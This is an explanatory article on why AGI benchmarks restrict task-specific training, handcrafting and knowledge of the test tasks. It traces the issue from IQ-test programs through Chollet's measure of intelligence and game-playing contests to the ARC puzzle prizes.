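# Rules against task-specific training and handcrafting in AGI benchmarks

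## How a test score can reflect the developer's work and not the system's ability

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks test one skill, such as translating text or labelling photographs. Fewer are designed to test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a machine that can learn and do about the same range of mental work as people. Designers of AGI benchmarks often set rules for how developers may prepare their systems. Some forbid task-specific training, which means training a system on the test's tasks or on tasks made to resemble them. Some forbid handcrafting, in which developers build their own knowledge of the test into a system through rules, prompts or tools. Many also keep the tasks secret from developers.

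These rules exist because a score depends on both the system's ability to handle a new problem and the work its developers did on that problem before the test. A reader cannot tell from the score alone how much each contributed. Programmers faced this difficulty long before modern machine learning, when they wrote programs to take human IQ tests.

### Programs that pass IQ tests

In the early 1960s Thomas Evans, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote ANALOGY, a program described in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964). It solved a kind of puzzle common in intelligence tests: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of the answer figures? A person first converted each line drawing by hand into a list of coordinates and curvatures. The first half of the program then split the drawings into objects, worked out relations among them (inside, above, left of)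 and searched for rotations, reflections and changes of size that would turn one object into another. The second half wrote rules for turning A into B, loosened each rule just enough that it also turned C into one of the answers, and picked the rule that kept the most detail.

Evans never gave ANALOGY a complete test, but he estimated that it could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 analogy questions on a test from the American Council on Education. The median score for college-preparatory students ranged from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. He expected the program to answer about 25 correctly after changes he had already worked out, chiefly a better routine for splitting drawings into parts and a longer list of relations. Those changes would have raised it from the level of a typical student to well above it, and the whole gain would have come from Evans's work. He had already done some work of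 this kind. When the basic method failed on a puzzle in which A changed into B vertically and C changed into the answer horizontally, an extension that swapped "left of" for "above" produced the right choice. Evans valued ANALOGY as a study of how a machine might represent pictures and rules, and he did not offer any of this as proof of intelligence.

In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) set out to show how little a program needs to get an average score on IQ tests. Their program was about 960 lines of Perl. They had found that nine forms of question recurred in published tests, and for each form they drew up a list of keywords and a rule. If a question contained words like "next", "number" and "sequence", the program treated it as a number series, checked whether the series was arithmetic, geometric, Fibonacci or one of a few other kinds, and computed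 the next term. To find a fragment that completes two words, it searched a word list by brute force.

The program had no code for six of the nine question forms, including matrices, picture questions and odd-one-out. When the program could not take a question with n possible answers, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a mark, the average score from guessing. They also retyped most of the questions before entering them. For instance, a puzzle printed as "wi..nt" had to be entered as "2-wi-nt".

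The program averaged 96.27 over twelve tests, where people average about 100, but its scores varied widely. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, 59 on a test from a company called I.Q. Test Labs, and 60 on one from Norway. It scored higher on tests heavy in mathematics and pattern recognition than on tests that rely on general knowledge and language. Sanghi and Dowe's own standard was that an IQ program should not be specific to one test, since a score over 120 on one and under 50 on another would be "rather abnormal".

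Completing number series has little practical use, but psychologists test it because, across large groups, people who do well on series also tend to do well on vocabulary, spatial puzzles, schoolwork and much else. An unpracticed person's score of 107 is therefore some evidence of how they would do on hundreds of tasks that were not on the test. This inference relies on the lack of practice. If someone had spent a month drilling the nine question forms, their score would be evidence mainly of their ability on those forms, and a psychologist would be right to discount it. The Perl program is an extreme case, because Sanghi and Dowe had coded the question forms into it and it could only guess at anything else.

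### A challenge to Watson, and a reply

In February 2011 Watson, a question-answering program from IBM, beat human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Detterman (2011) responded in *A challenge to Watson* that psychologists who study human intelligence would construct a unique battery of tests and give an IQ score to any computer that took it. The challenge had two levels. At the lower level, programmers could supply data and then add algorithms to organize it. At the higher level, they had to supply every algorithm before any data arrived, and the information had to organize itself, as Detterman held that it does in people. He wrote that only a machine that passed the higher level "could be said to be truly intelligent".

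The levels differ in what the programmers know when they write their code. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, read the lower level as the case in which the programmer has seen the type of test in advance. Detterman had doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that this had in effect happened eight years earlier, with the Perl program. That program was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work and used a list of 25,143 words.

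They conceded that the program might qualify only for the lower level, but added that it had passed tests it had not seen beforehand. Those tests used new questions of old types. New questions give little protection when anyone can guess their form, and IQ tests have used a small set of forms for a century.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were sure that the psychologists could invent forms that the program would fail, but thought this would prove little. Someone would improve the program, the psychologists would write a harder battery, and the cycle would repeat. They compared this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A CAPTCHA uses tasks that people currently find easy and machines find hard, and its designers replace it when machines catch up. A battery chosen this way would separate people from the machines of a given year, and its link to intelligence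 would be incidental.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also reported a finding that counts against Detterman's higher level. In a project on tests that would suit any kind of subject, some simple algorithms, fixed in advance and not prepared for the tasks, scored better than humans on a diverse, randomly generated set of tasks they had not met before. A ban on preparation therefore rules out only one explanation of a high score. Another is that the tasks happened to suit machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo attribute part of the problem to the lack of any normal population of machines. A psychologist can judge how hard an item is by how many people fail it, but a programmer can write a machine that fails the easy items and gets the hard ones right.

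Later programs confirmed the worry about preparation. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about thirty programs that take intelligence tests, from ANALOGY onward. Many developers had specialized their programs to the task and hard-wired some or most of the solution. Very few programs handled more than one kind of test. Adding more kinds would not help much by itself, because a developer can use what the survey calls the "big switch approach", a small program that recognizes the type of problem and passes it to one of many narrow solvers. The Perl program fits this description. The survey recommended using software to generate new problems, with generators varied enough that nobody could write a solver for each.

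### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer François Chollet turned these complaints into a definition of intelligence. Nearly every benchmark measures skill at a task, which can come from the system's own capacity to learn, from prior knowledge that developers put in, or from a very large amount of training data. With enough prior knowledge or training data, an experimenter can produce as much skill as desired. For example, if developers could list every situation that a game can produce, with the best move for each, a system that looked up its moves in that table would play perfectly without any intelligence. Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from some 45,000 years of simulated play. It beat champions, but within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

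If developers can give a system skill at a task through task-specific training or handcrafting, a test of intelligence has to measure generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes two kinds, based on who has met the earlier situations. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not met. This is the usual sense in machine learning, where researchers train a model on some examples and score it on others. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met.

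The Perl program shows why the difference matters. It had no training phase, so every test question was new to it, and by the system-centric standard it generalized rather well. But Sanghi and Dowe had studied many IQ tests. By the developer-aware standard, only question forms absent from those tests would count, and the program failed on those. This standard in effect treats the developers as part of the system, so anything they had seen counts as seen by the system.

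Generalization also comes in degrees. Chollet's lowest degree is no generalization, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game. Local generalization, which he also calls robustness, covers new cases of a known task from a known source, as when a classifier sorts new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization, or flexibility, covers a wide class of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee. A household robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks, across an open range of domains, that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. In 2019 Chollet gave living things as the only example. A program for known forms of IQ question has only local generalization, although the test it passes aims to measure something close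 to extreme generalization.

From this Chollet derives his definition: intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. For each task, schematically, the system earns skill multiplied by generalization, divided by the sum of priors and experience. With some of the indices left out, the full formula for the case in which a system reaches a set level of skill is:

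$$I_{IS,\,scope} = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in scope}\left[\omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T} P_C \, \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

IS stands for the intelligent system, and scope is the range of tasks the measure averages over.

- T is a single task. θ is the level of skill that counts as sufficient on it, and ω is a weight for how much the examiner values that task.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one particular course of training. The sum runs over all the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, and each counts in proportion to its probability, P with the subscript C.
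- P with the subscripts IS and T stands for priors: the share of a solution to the task that the system already contains at the start of training.
- E is experience: the share of the solution that the training data newly supply. Data that repeat what the system already contains add nothing.
- GD is generalization difficulty: the share of the solution that is still missing after one takes into account both the system's starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples. (Chollet's prose at one point describes it as the share those things explain, but his equation gives the remainder.)

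Chollet measures the share of a solution that a system starts with using algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. The solution used for reference is the shortest program that performs the task well enough. If that program is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already has the untrained system would need only 400 more bits to write it down, the system's priors on that task are 0.6.

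Handcrafting therefore raises the priors term. Each keyword list that Sanghi and Dowe typed in gave their program part of the solution from the start. Task-specific training raises the experience term, because the system gets parts of the solution later, from the examples. Both terms are in the denominator, so raising either one lowers the result for a given level of skill.

Suppose two systems each solve 80 percent of a set of puzzles, and an adequate solution requires 1,000 bits of information. The first system's developers studied such puzzles for a year and built in 900 of those bits as rules, and the system learns another 50 from worked examples. The second system is a general learner that starts with 100 relevant bits and learns 200 from the same sort of examples. For simplicity, assume that each system learns everything its examples contain.

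| System | Score | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 80% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| General learner | 80% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.33 |

The two systems tie on a leaderboard, but by Chollet's measure the general learner scores about 44 times higher, because it had to bridge a gap of 700 bits by itself and the handcrafted system a gap of 50. Much of that factor comes from the difficulty term. If only the preparation in the denominator counted, the general learner would lead by about three to one. If the handcrafted system's developers had instead written no rules and trained a plain learner on a million similar puzzles, priors would fall to 0.10 and experience would rise to 0.85, but the result would still be 0.05. The formula does not distinguish knowledge that developers wrote as rules from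 knowledge they supplied as training data, which is why rules against handcrafting and rules against task-specific training tend to appear together.

Prepared skill can still be useful. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays has no reason to care whether the software learned the skill or developers spent a decade writing rules for it, as long as the X-rays it will read resemble those in the test. Preparation matters when someone uses the score to predict how the system will do on work that nobody prepared it for, a prediction that the word "general" invites.

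### Why designers use secrecy and rules instead

The bit counts in the example were assumed, but in practice no one can calculate them. There is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that does a given job, because a shorter one that nobody has thought of may always exist. A compression program gives only an upper limit on the shortest program's length. For most tasks of interest, such as writing a sound legal argument, no one could even describe the reference solution. Measuring a system's priors on a task would also require extracting them from its entire starting state.

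*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique in the form of a dialogue, observes that Chollet states his ideas in the language of algorithmic information theory but proves no theorems with it, and calls the formalization "not even sound in a sense". Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, accept the framework but object that it gives no number for generalization difficulty. They built a substitute called the g-index. In their scheme, a system reads a task in English and writes a program for it as a diagram of connected blocks. A scoring function compares that diagram with a reference answer, without running either. The same comparison between the new task and its nearest neighbours in the training set measures how unfamiliar the task is. This can be computed, but only if every task fits one special programming language and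 someone supplies the correct program in advance. It also measures distance from the training set, which leaves out whatever the developers knew.

Chollet concedes that measuring priors exactly is impractical. This seriously limits the formula's use as a measuring tool, but it does less damage to the argument that developers can raise a system's skill by adding priors or training data. That argument only requires knowing whether each term rises or falls. For example, a keyword list clearly comes from the programmer, even if no one has measured how much information it contains.

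When benchmark designers cannot measure preparation and subtract it from the score, most try to keep it low, or at least similar for everyone. Chollet's guidelines take this approach. The evaluation tasks should be new to the system and its developers, so that no one can practise for them. The designer should control how much training data a system may use, and should avoid tasks for which developers can generate as many examples as they like. The benchmark should list the priors it assumes. If people and machines are to take the same test, those priors should be close to the ones people are born with or acquire very early, such as the notions of an object, a number or a goal. Chollet also asks, as psychologists have long done for their own tests, that repeated runs agree and that the designer show what the score predicts. He tried to follow these guidelines in his puzzle set, the Abstraction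 and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

Designers usually keep tasks new by using a held-out set, meaning test tasks that they hide from the system during training and, in the strict sense, from its developers too. In a Georgia Tech course, for example, students write a program to solve puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test. According to Georgia Tech's *Project Overview (Fall 2022)* (2022), they can look at the "Basic" and "Challenge" problems while they work, but their grade depends on the Basic problems and on "Test" problems that they do not see. A student who writes a special case for each Basic problem will do well on that half of the grade but badly on the Test half.

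That student's program would show overfitting, which is success on known tasks that does not carry over to new ones. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, is a different fault that can also inflate a score. It does not have to be deliberate. A developer who trains a model on a large part of the public internet will take in any benchmark posted there, answers included, and may not know it.

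In modern systems, a developer's knowledge can also enter through the software around the model. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so to take a test it needs a harness (some developers say scaffold), which sets its prompt, its tools, its memory and the loop in which it acts. Some of this software is routine infrastructure, but a harness can also contain advice about the test, a tool that does the hard step, or a routine that rewrites each problem into a form that the model handles well. Sanghi and Dowe did this kind of rewriting by hand, turning "wi..nt" into "2-wi-nt". A harness can do it automatically thousands of times, and people who read the final score may never learn that it happened.

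Benchmark designers can limit how much a score reflects the developer's work by hiding the tasks or by restricting developers' methods, and public arguments about benchmarks often confuse the two. Hiding the tasks limits what developers can know but not the methods they use. They may still write rules, train on similar problems and build any harness they like, as entrants in the ARC puzzle contests do. This approach is convenient because the organizer doesn't have to inspect anyone's code or trust claims about training data. But it conceals only how the hidden tasks differ from the published examples. If they share a form, developers can prepare for that form, and their system may succeed in the way the Perl program did on IQ tests it had never seen.

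Rules on preparation limit what developers may do, whether or not they know the tasks. The organizer may ban training on the benchmark's public examples, tools built for the test, or human help during the run. Detterman's higher level was such a restriction, because it fixed when programmers had to hand over their algorithms. A rule of this kind can work even on a test that everyone has read, and it covers preparation for a known test format, which secrecy doesn't prevent. It is also much harder to enforce than secrecy, because someone has to decide whether a calculator is an ordinary tool or part of the answer, and find out what went into a training set that its owner keeps private. One way around the enforcement problem is to choose tasks so varied that special preparation helps little, and to reveal them only once the programs are finished. Organizers of general game playing contests tried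 this in the 2000s, with games whose rules the programmers had not seen.

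## Game-playing contests in which programmers did not know the games

The first General Game Playing competition was held in 2005 at the annual conference of AAAI, an American association of AI researchers, with a $10,000 prize. Its organizers, led by Michael Genesereth of Stanford University, criticized programs like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue could not play checkers, and its programmers had done most of the interesting analysis before any match began. IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* quotes Genesereth as asking "where is the intelligence in artificial intelligence".

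Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, describe the goal as a system that learns to play a wide variety of games from only a description of the rules. The organizers did not tell entrants which games their programs would play. Each program received the rules when its match started and then had to play without human help.

### From the rules to the first move

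Programs receive the rules in the Game Description Language (GDL), a simple form of logic. GDL represents a position as a list of facts, such as "the top left cell holds an X" and "white is to move". A small fixed vocabulary specifies who the players are, which facts hold at the start, which moves are legal, which facts hold after a move, when the game ends, and how many points out of 100 each player gets for each ending. Noughts and crosses takes fewer than 50 lines, according to Genesereth and Björnsson, and chess takes several hundred.

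A match begins when a central program, the Game Manager, sends each player a start message. In an example that the organizers published for noughts and crosses, the message assigns one player the role of white, provides the rules in GDL, and allows 90 seconds to prepare and 30 seconds per move. It does not give the name of the game or, in the first contest, the identity of the opponent. Later contests allowed more time. IEEE Spectrum reports 5 or 10 minutes to prepare and one minute per move.

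The player applies the rules for the starting position and finds nine blank cells, with white to move. From the rules for legal moves it derives nine options for white, one per cell, and one for black, which is to do nothing. A typical player from the later contests would choose among the nine by simulating games. It marks a cell, works out the new position, picks random legal moves for both sides until the game is over, and records the score: 100 for a white line, 50 for a draw, 0 for a black line. After thousands of simulated games, it compares the average score of each opening move. Games that open in the centre do best on average because the centre cell is on four of the eight possible lines, while a corner is on three and a side cell on two. The program finds this out even though no programmer has programmed in anything about the centre. It signals that it is ready, the Game Manager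 requests a first move, and it marks the centre. If it had taken more than 30 seconds, the Game Manager would have picked an arbitrary legal move for it.

Cluneplayer, by Jim Clune, won the first contest with a different method. Clune gave it several general measures of a good position, such as having many legal moves, leaving the opponent few, and being close to a winning state. During the preparation time, the program played practice games to estimate how much weight to give each measure in that game. This method failed in the final of the 2006 contest, where the game was a variant of checkers with forced moves. Cluneplayer had put a heavy weight on limiting its opponent's options, and the best way it could find to do that was to sacrifice its own pieces, usually without any chance to recapture. Fluxplayer won the contest.

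From 2007, a method called Monte Carlo tree search replaced these measures. It refines the simulation method described above by favouring simulated moves that have done well so far, rather than picking every one at random. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won with it in 2007, 2008 and 2012, and by 2013 almost every entrant used some version. In demonstration matches against people, a human won the first and computers won the rest.

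Monte Carlo tree search requires less from programmers than Clune's method did, because it needs no guidance on what makes a position good. But programmers could still prepare for the contest. Every game was finite and came with complete rules, so a program could simulate it, and a faster simulator could run more simulations per move. Genesereth and Björnsson report that compiling GDL into more efficient code can speed up a player by orders of magnitude. They attribute the progress since 2005 partly to major innovations and partly to "tuning and tweaking". Developers could do a lot of this work without seeing any of the test games.

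### Video games with hidden rules

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) began in 2014, out of a similar dissatisfaction with contests built on a single game. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu et al., 2018) gives the example of a simulated car-racing contest that ran for more than five years. The entries got faster, but they relied more and more on engineering specific to that game. GVGAI's founders wanted to make such engineering impossible, so they tested programs on games that the entrants had not seen and designed new ones for every contest.

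The games are simple, two-dimensional and arcade-style. Designers write them in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), specifying the objects in a game, what happens when two collide, and how the game ends. The program never receives these rules, which makes the task harder than in General Game Playing, where it does. It gets the positions of objects and the score. In the main contest it also gets a forward model, a simulator that lets it copy the current state and try out actions. It has 40 milliseconds to choose each action. If it takes between 40 and 50, it loses its turn, and if it takes longer, the organizers disqualify it.

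The organizers sorted the games into sets of ten, with five levels per game. Public sets came with the software, and entrants could practise on them freely. The organizers kept a validation set on their server under anonymous names, and entrants could submit programs to it before the deadline and see preliminary rankings. A private test set, used after the deadline, determined the final rankings. Entrants could therefore tune their programs to the public games directly and to the validation games by trial and error. Some entrants did tune on the public games. One, whose program was overall two-player champion in 2016 and 2018, used them to set two parameters of the program's learning routine. Such tuning helped in the final only if it also improved play on the test games.

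The most successful entry, YOLOBOT, won four of the eight single-player contests from 2014 to 2018. It starts with a systematic search for a winning sequence of actions and switches to Monte Carlo tree search if the game turns out to involve chance. This resembles the "big switch approach" that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described in programs for IQ tests, but YOLOBOT switches between two general search methods rather than between solvers for particular puzzles. Its developers could know without seeing the test games that some would involve chance and some would not.

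Even with this kind of preparation, the best programs rarely won more than about half the time on a contest's games, and on many games they almost never won, according to Perez-Liebana and colleagues. Variants of Monte Carlo tree search struggled to win more than a quarter of the time across the full library of over a hundred single-player games. The short time limit only partly explained this. When one researcher gave the method up to 30 times its usual time, it lost less often but won hardly any more games.

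### Atari games for tuning and Atari games for testing

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013, lets software play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Researchers use it mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, in this case the points it scores. AI researchers did not write the games, so they could not have designed them to suit their own methods. But the games had been on sale for decades, so they could not be secret.

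Under ALE's rule, researchers were to choose a learning method's hyperparameters on a small number of training games. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the size of each learning step. Researchers were then to run the method on the remaining games, ideally once, with no changes afterwards.

The rule restricts developers but not the agent (a system that acts in an environment), which usually trains at length on each test game before being scored. Only the agent's settings are supposed to be chosen without knowledge of that game. A high score is evidence that one learning method works on many games without adjustment, but not that the trained agent could play a game it had not practised. In the original ALE, a high score was weak evidence even of skill, because each game started in the same state and always responded to the same actions in the same way, so an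 agent could score well by memorizing a good sequence of button presses.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, proposed fixing that with "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. They also found that later work had applied the split between training and test games inconsistently. Some researchers chose hyperparameters on the entire suite, and others optimized them for each game separately. Machado and colleagues argued for returning to the split.

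Some later projects followed part of this rule. *Never Give Up* (2020), which introduced an agent built to explore, compared settings on 8 games, kept the combination that beat the human benchmark on the most of them, and used it for all 57. *Faster Deep Reinforcement Learning with Slower Online Network* (2021) tuned one new setting on 6 games, used it on all 55, and copied the other settings from an existing baseline. This is much better than tuning on each game, although the overall results still include the games used for tuning. *Atari-5* (2022) proposes a cleaner arrangement, with one small set of games for tuning and another set of five for reporting results.

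Even a strict split cannot keep out what researchers have learned from years of papers about the same 60 or so games. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) suggests that one could argue the settings of Rainbow, a well-known agent, were tuned too closely to the Atari benchmark with 200 million frames of play per game, and those of DER, another well-known agent, to the version with only 100,000 steps. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the field as in many ways "back to where we started", with researchers tuning to each environment and selecting which problems to report.

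### Evaluation overfitting

Researchers had described this problem before ALE existed. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) used "evaluation overfitting" for any case where an algorithm does well in a test but not across the target distribution, the range of conditions the test is supposed to represent. This includes ordinary overfitting to training examples and also environment overfitting, in which the designer fits the learning algorithm itself to the environment where it will run.

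Their example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The best way to drive the car is well known, so a designer could program it in, call the result a learning algorithm, and outscore every competitor that actually learned. Honest researchers unintentionally do a milder version of this each time they adjust a setting and rerun the simulator. A shortage of data limits such tuning in other kinds of machine learning, but a simulator produces as much data as the designer wants.

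Whiteson and colleagues proposed to test each algorithm on many environments drawn at random. They define a generalized environment as a pair ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. Each trial uses a fresh draw θ, and the expected score of an agent x is

$$\mathbb{E}[S_x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[S_x \mid \theta]\,\big]$$

This is the agent's expected score in each environment, averaged over environments and weighted by how likely each one is. In a helicopter task from an earlier competition, for example, each randomly drawn environment had a different wind, and the program had to adapt to it during the flight. An average can mislead when environments use different scoring scales, so they also suggest comparing two agents by P(Sₓ > S_y), the probability that x outscores y in the same randomly drawn environment. GVGAI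 handles this problem by ranking entrants within each game and adding up points for rank.

The proposal has an open and a secret version. In the open version, designers know the distribution and can practise on as many draws as they like, except the ones the evaluator will use. In the secret version, they see only a fixed sample of environments. The secret version protects better when the evaluator's distribution only approximates the real target, but it requires a trusted third party to keep the distribution secret. Whiteson and colleagues thought this was feasible for a single competition but probably infeasible for comparing algorithms over several years.

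They tested the idea on tile coding, a technique that divides the range of each measurement (the car's position, for instance) into tiles and learns a value for each. The ordinary technique needs to know the range in advance. An adaptive version stretches its tiles as new values turn up. The researchers made many variants of Mountain Car and two other standard tasks by adding noise and rescaling, shifting or distorting the measurements. They compared the adaptive version with one that had a fixed range wide enough for every variant and a "cheater" that received the correct range each time. For each version they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 environments and ran the best on 100 new ones. The adaptive version clearly beat the wide fixed range on all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater. In a single environment it would have shown no advantage, because a designer could have looked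 up the range. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the distribution to favour the adaptive version. They wanted to show that this kind of test can detect a useful ability that the usual one misses.

### New games of a familiar kind

Developers could still specialize in a class of games when the individual games were hidden or drawn at random. Entrants in General Game Playing knew GDL, and they knew that many games would be variants of existing ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or nine games of noughts and crosses at once. GVGAI entrants knew VGDL and had a large library of examples. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), an early proposal to use game description languages in this way, concedes that restricting a benchmark to games biases it and makes it less general.

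There is some evidence of how the programs coped when games departed from the usual pattern. One example is Cluneplayer's sacrifices in the 2006 final, though a single match proves little. *Deceptive Games* (2018) tested GVGAI entries on new VGDL games designed to lure programs away from the best strategy. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that the rankings differed significantly from the competition's. They also describe an experiment on the 2014 and 2015 winners, in which researchers made the forward model inaccurate, replaced some of the programs' chosen actions, or took points away for certain actions. The strong entries got worse, and the simple sample programs that came with the software rose to the top of the rankings. Programs that planned an exact route, including YOLOBOT, handled the noise very badly.

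Some of the winners' advantage therefore came from being well suited to the contest's conditions, such as an accurate simulator. But the deceptive games were built to exploit weaknesses, so they are not a fair sample of unusual games. In the noise experiment, some programs still did better than others under almost all conditions. Neither study tested programs outside VGDL. Genesereth and Björnsson wrote in 2013 that the technology from General Game Playing was not yet widely used outside games.

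Chollet approves of GVGAI's use of unseen games, an approach ARC-AGI-3 also takes. He is more critical of the Atari suite, which does not test developer-aware generalization because developers know all the games in advance. He also criticizes benchmarks such as CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, which test a system on unseen levels of a game it has trained on. In his view, this tests only local generalization.

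GVGAI itself moved in this direction when it added a contest for systems that learn without a forward model. In 2018 the organizers published all three games and two levels of each, and kept only the other three levels of each game secret. *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (2020) describes the same format. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report 2018 results that show that an unseen level can require little generalization. The organizers ran DQN, a widely used learning method, for comparison. On the first game, it scored 61.5 on a hidden level that closely resembled a published one, where a program that moved at random scored −0.5. On the other two hidden levels DQN scored −1 and 0.3, about the same as random play.

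Chollet adds that when developers have the program that generates a game's levels, they can "cheat" by training on as many levels as they like. Whiteson and colleagues allow this in their open version. They count an algorithm customized to the published distribution as fitted, not overfitted, provided the evaluator cares about that distribution. That is reasonable for a helicopter that has to hover in a known range of winds, but much less so for a test of general intelligence, because nobody can write down the distribution of everything such a system might face.

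## The ARC puzzle contests, where tasks are hidden and any method is allowed

People wrote the tasks in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) by hand, each with its own logic, and did not use a level generator, so that developers could not practise on endless new examples. When Chollet released the corpus in 2019, he published 800 tasks and held back others for scoring. Organizers have run prize contests on the hidden tasks since 2020.

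### What a task looks like

Each task consists of a few worked examples and a question. An example is a pair of grids, an input and an output. Every cell has one of ten colours, which a program receives as digits. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and apply it to a new input. Here is an invented task, much smaller and easier than real ones, in which 0 is a blank cell:

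```
   Example 1            Example 2            Test
2 0 0     2 2 2      0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 7     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 3 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 0 0      0 4 0     4 4 4      0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

Several rules fit the first example, such as "colour the top row" or "extend the coloured cell to the right", but the second example rules out both of these. Both examples fit the rule that a coloured cell fills its whole row. The test grid has two coloured cells, which neither example had, and applying the rule gives a row of 7s, a row of 3s and a blank row.

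Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and most tasks have two to five worked examples. The solver must produce the whole output grid rather than choose from a list of possible answers. It may submit two answers, and a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong. The tasks require only notions that children have by about age four, not language or facts about the world. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the original hidden tasks scored 97 and 98 percent.

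The original corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training tasks, 400 harder public evaluation tasks and 100 private ones. In 2024 the organizers added a semi-private set of 100 tasks for testing commercial models, which run on their owners' computers and so have to be sent the tasks over the internet. A harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025 with 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks.

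### The rules of the contests

The first contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has organized the contests since 2024. Entrants submit a program, and Kaggle runs it on the hidden tasks without internet access, so the program cannot send the tasks to its developers or query a larger model elsewhere.

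The organizers also limit computing power. In 2024 each program could run for up to 12 hours on one graphics processor, at a cost of about $10. In 2025 each could run for the same time on four processors, at a cost of about $50. Without a limit, an entrant with a data centre could solve the puzzles by trying enormous numbers of candidate rules, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

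Winners must publish their code. A team called MindsAI had the highest score in 2024, 55.5 percent, but kept its program private and received no prize. The next year the organizers required teams to publish before learning their final scores, according to ARC Prize's 2025 competition page.

None of these rules forbids specialization, so entrants may submit a program that can only solve ARC tasks. They may study the 800 public tasks, write a library of operations on coloured grids, and generate hundreds of thousands of ARC-like puzzles to train on.

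### What won

The winner in 2020, who competed as icecuber, wrote a library of grid operations and a program that searched through combinations of them. A program of this type tries each operation, then each sequence of two, and so on. It keeps any sequence that turns every example input into the right output and applies it to the test grid. It would solve the invented task above in one step if a programmer had anticipated the idea and written an operation that extends a cell along its row. Longer rules take much more computation to find, because a library of 100 operations gives 10,000 sequences of two and 100 million sequences of four.

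Icecuber's program solved 20 percent of the private tasks. No entry based on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) scored above 1 percent that year. When the organizers later pooled the 2020 entries, they found that 49 percent of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, all with variations of brute-force search. Chollet and his co-organizers concluded that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 carried little information about progress towards AGI.

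In 2024 a team called the ARChitects won with 53.5 percent, using test-time training. They started with a language model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Systems of this kind first train on ARC-like puzzles. Some used a generator that makes unlimited new versions of the 400 public training tasks, or a collection of 400,000 synthetic tasks, so developers now had the endless practice material that the hand-written corpus was meant to prevent them from having. When such a system meets a hidden task, it makes many variants of that task's worked examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them. It briefly trains on these variants, updating its parameters, and then predicts the test output. The ARChitects also favoured answers that stayed the same when they transformed the puzzle.

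Updating the weights mattered a great deal. As of 2024, no language model that predicted the output grid directly had scored above 11 percent with fixed weights. But brute-force search had improved too, and one entry that used it scored 40 percent and took third place.

For ARC-AGI-2, the designers tried to write tasks that would defeat brute-force search, often by combining several rules that affect one another. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) also reports how earlier winners scored on the new tasks. On the semi-private sets, the ARChitects' 2024 program fell from 56 percent on ARC-AGI-1 to 2.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and icecuber's fell from 17 percent to 1.6 percent. The paper treats anything below 5 percent as noise. Specialization is only part of the explanation, since o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, fell from 53 percent to 3 percent.

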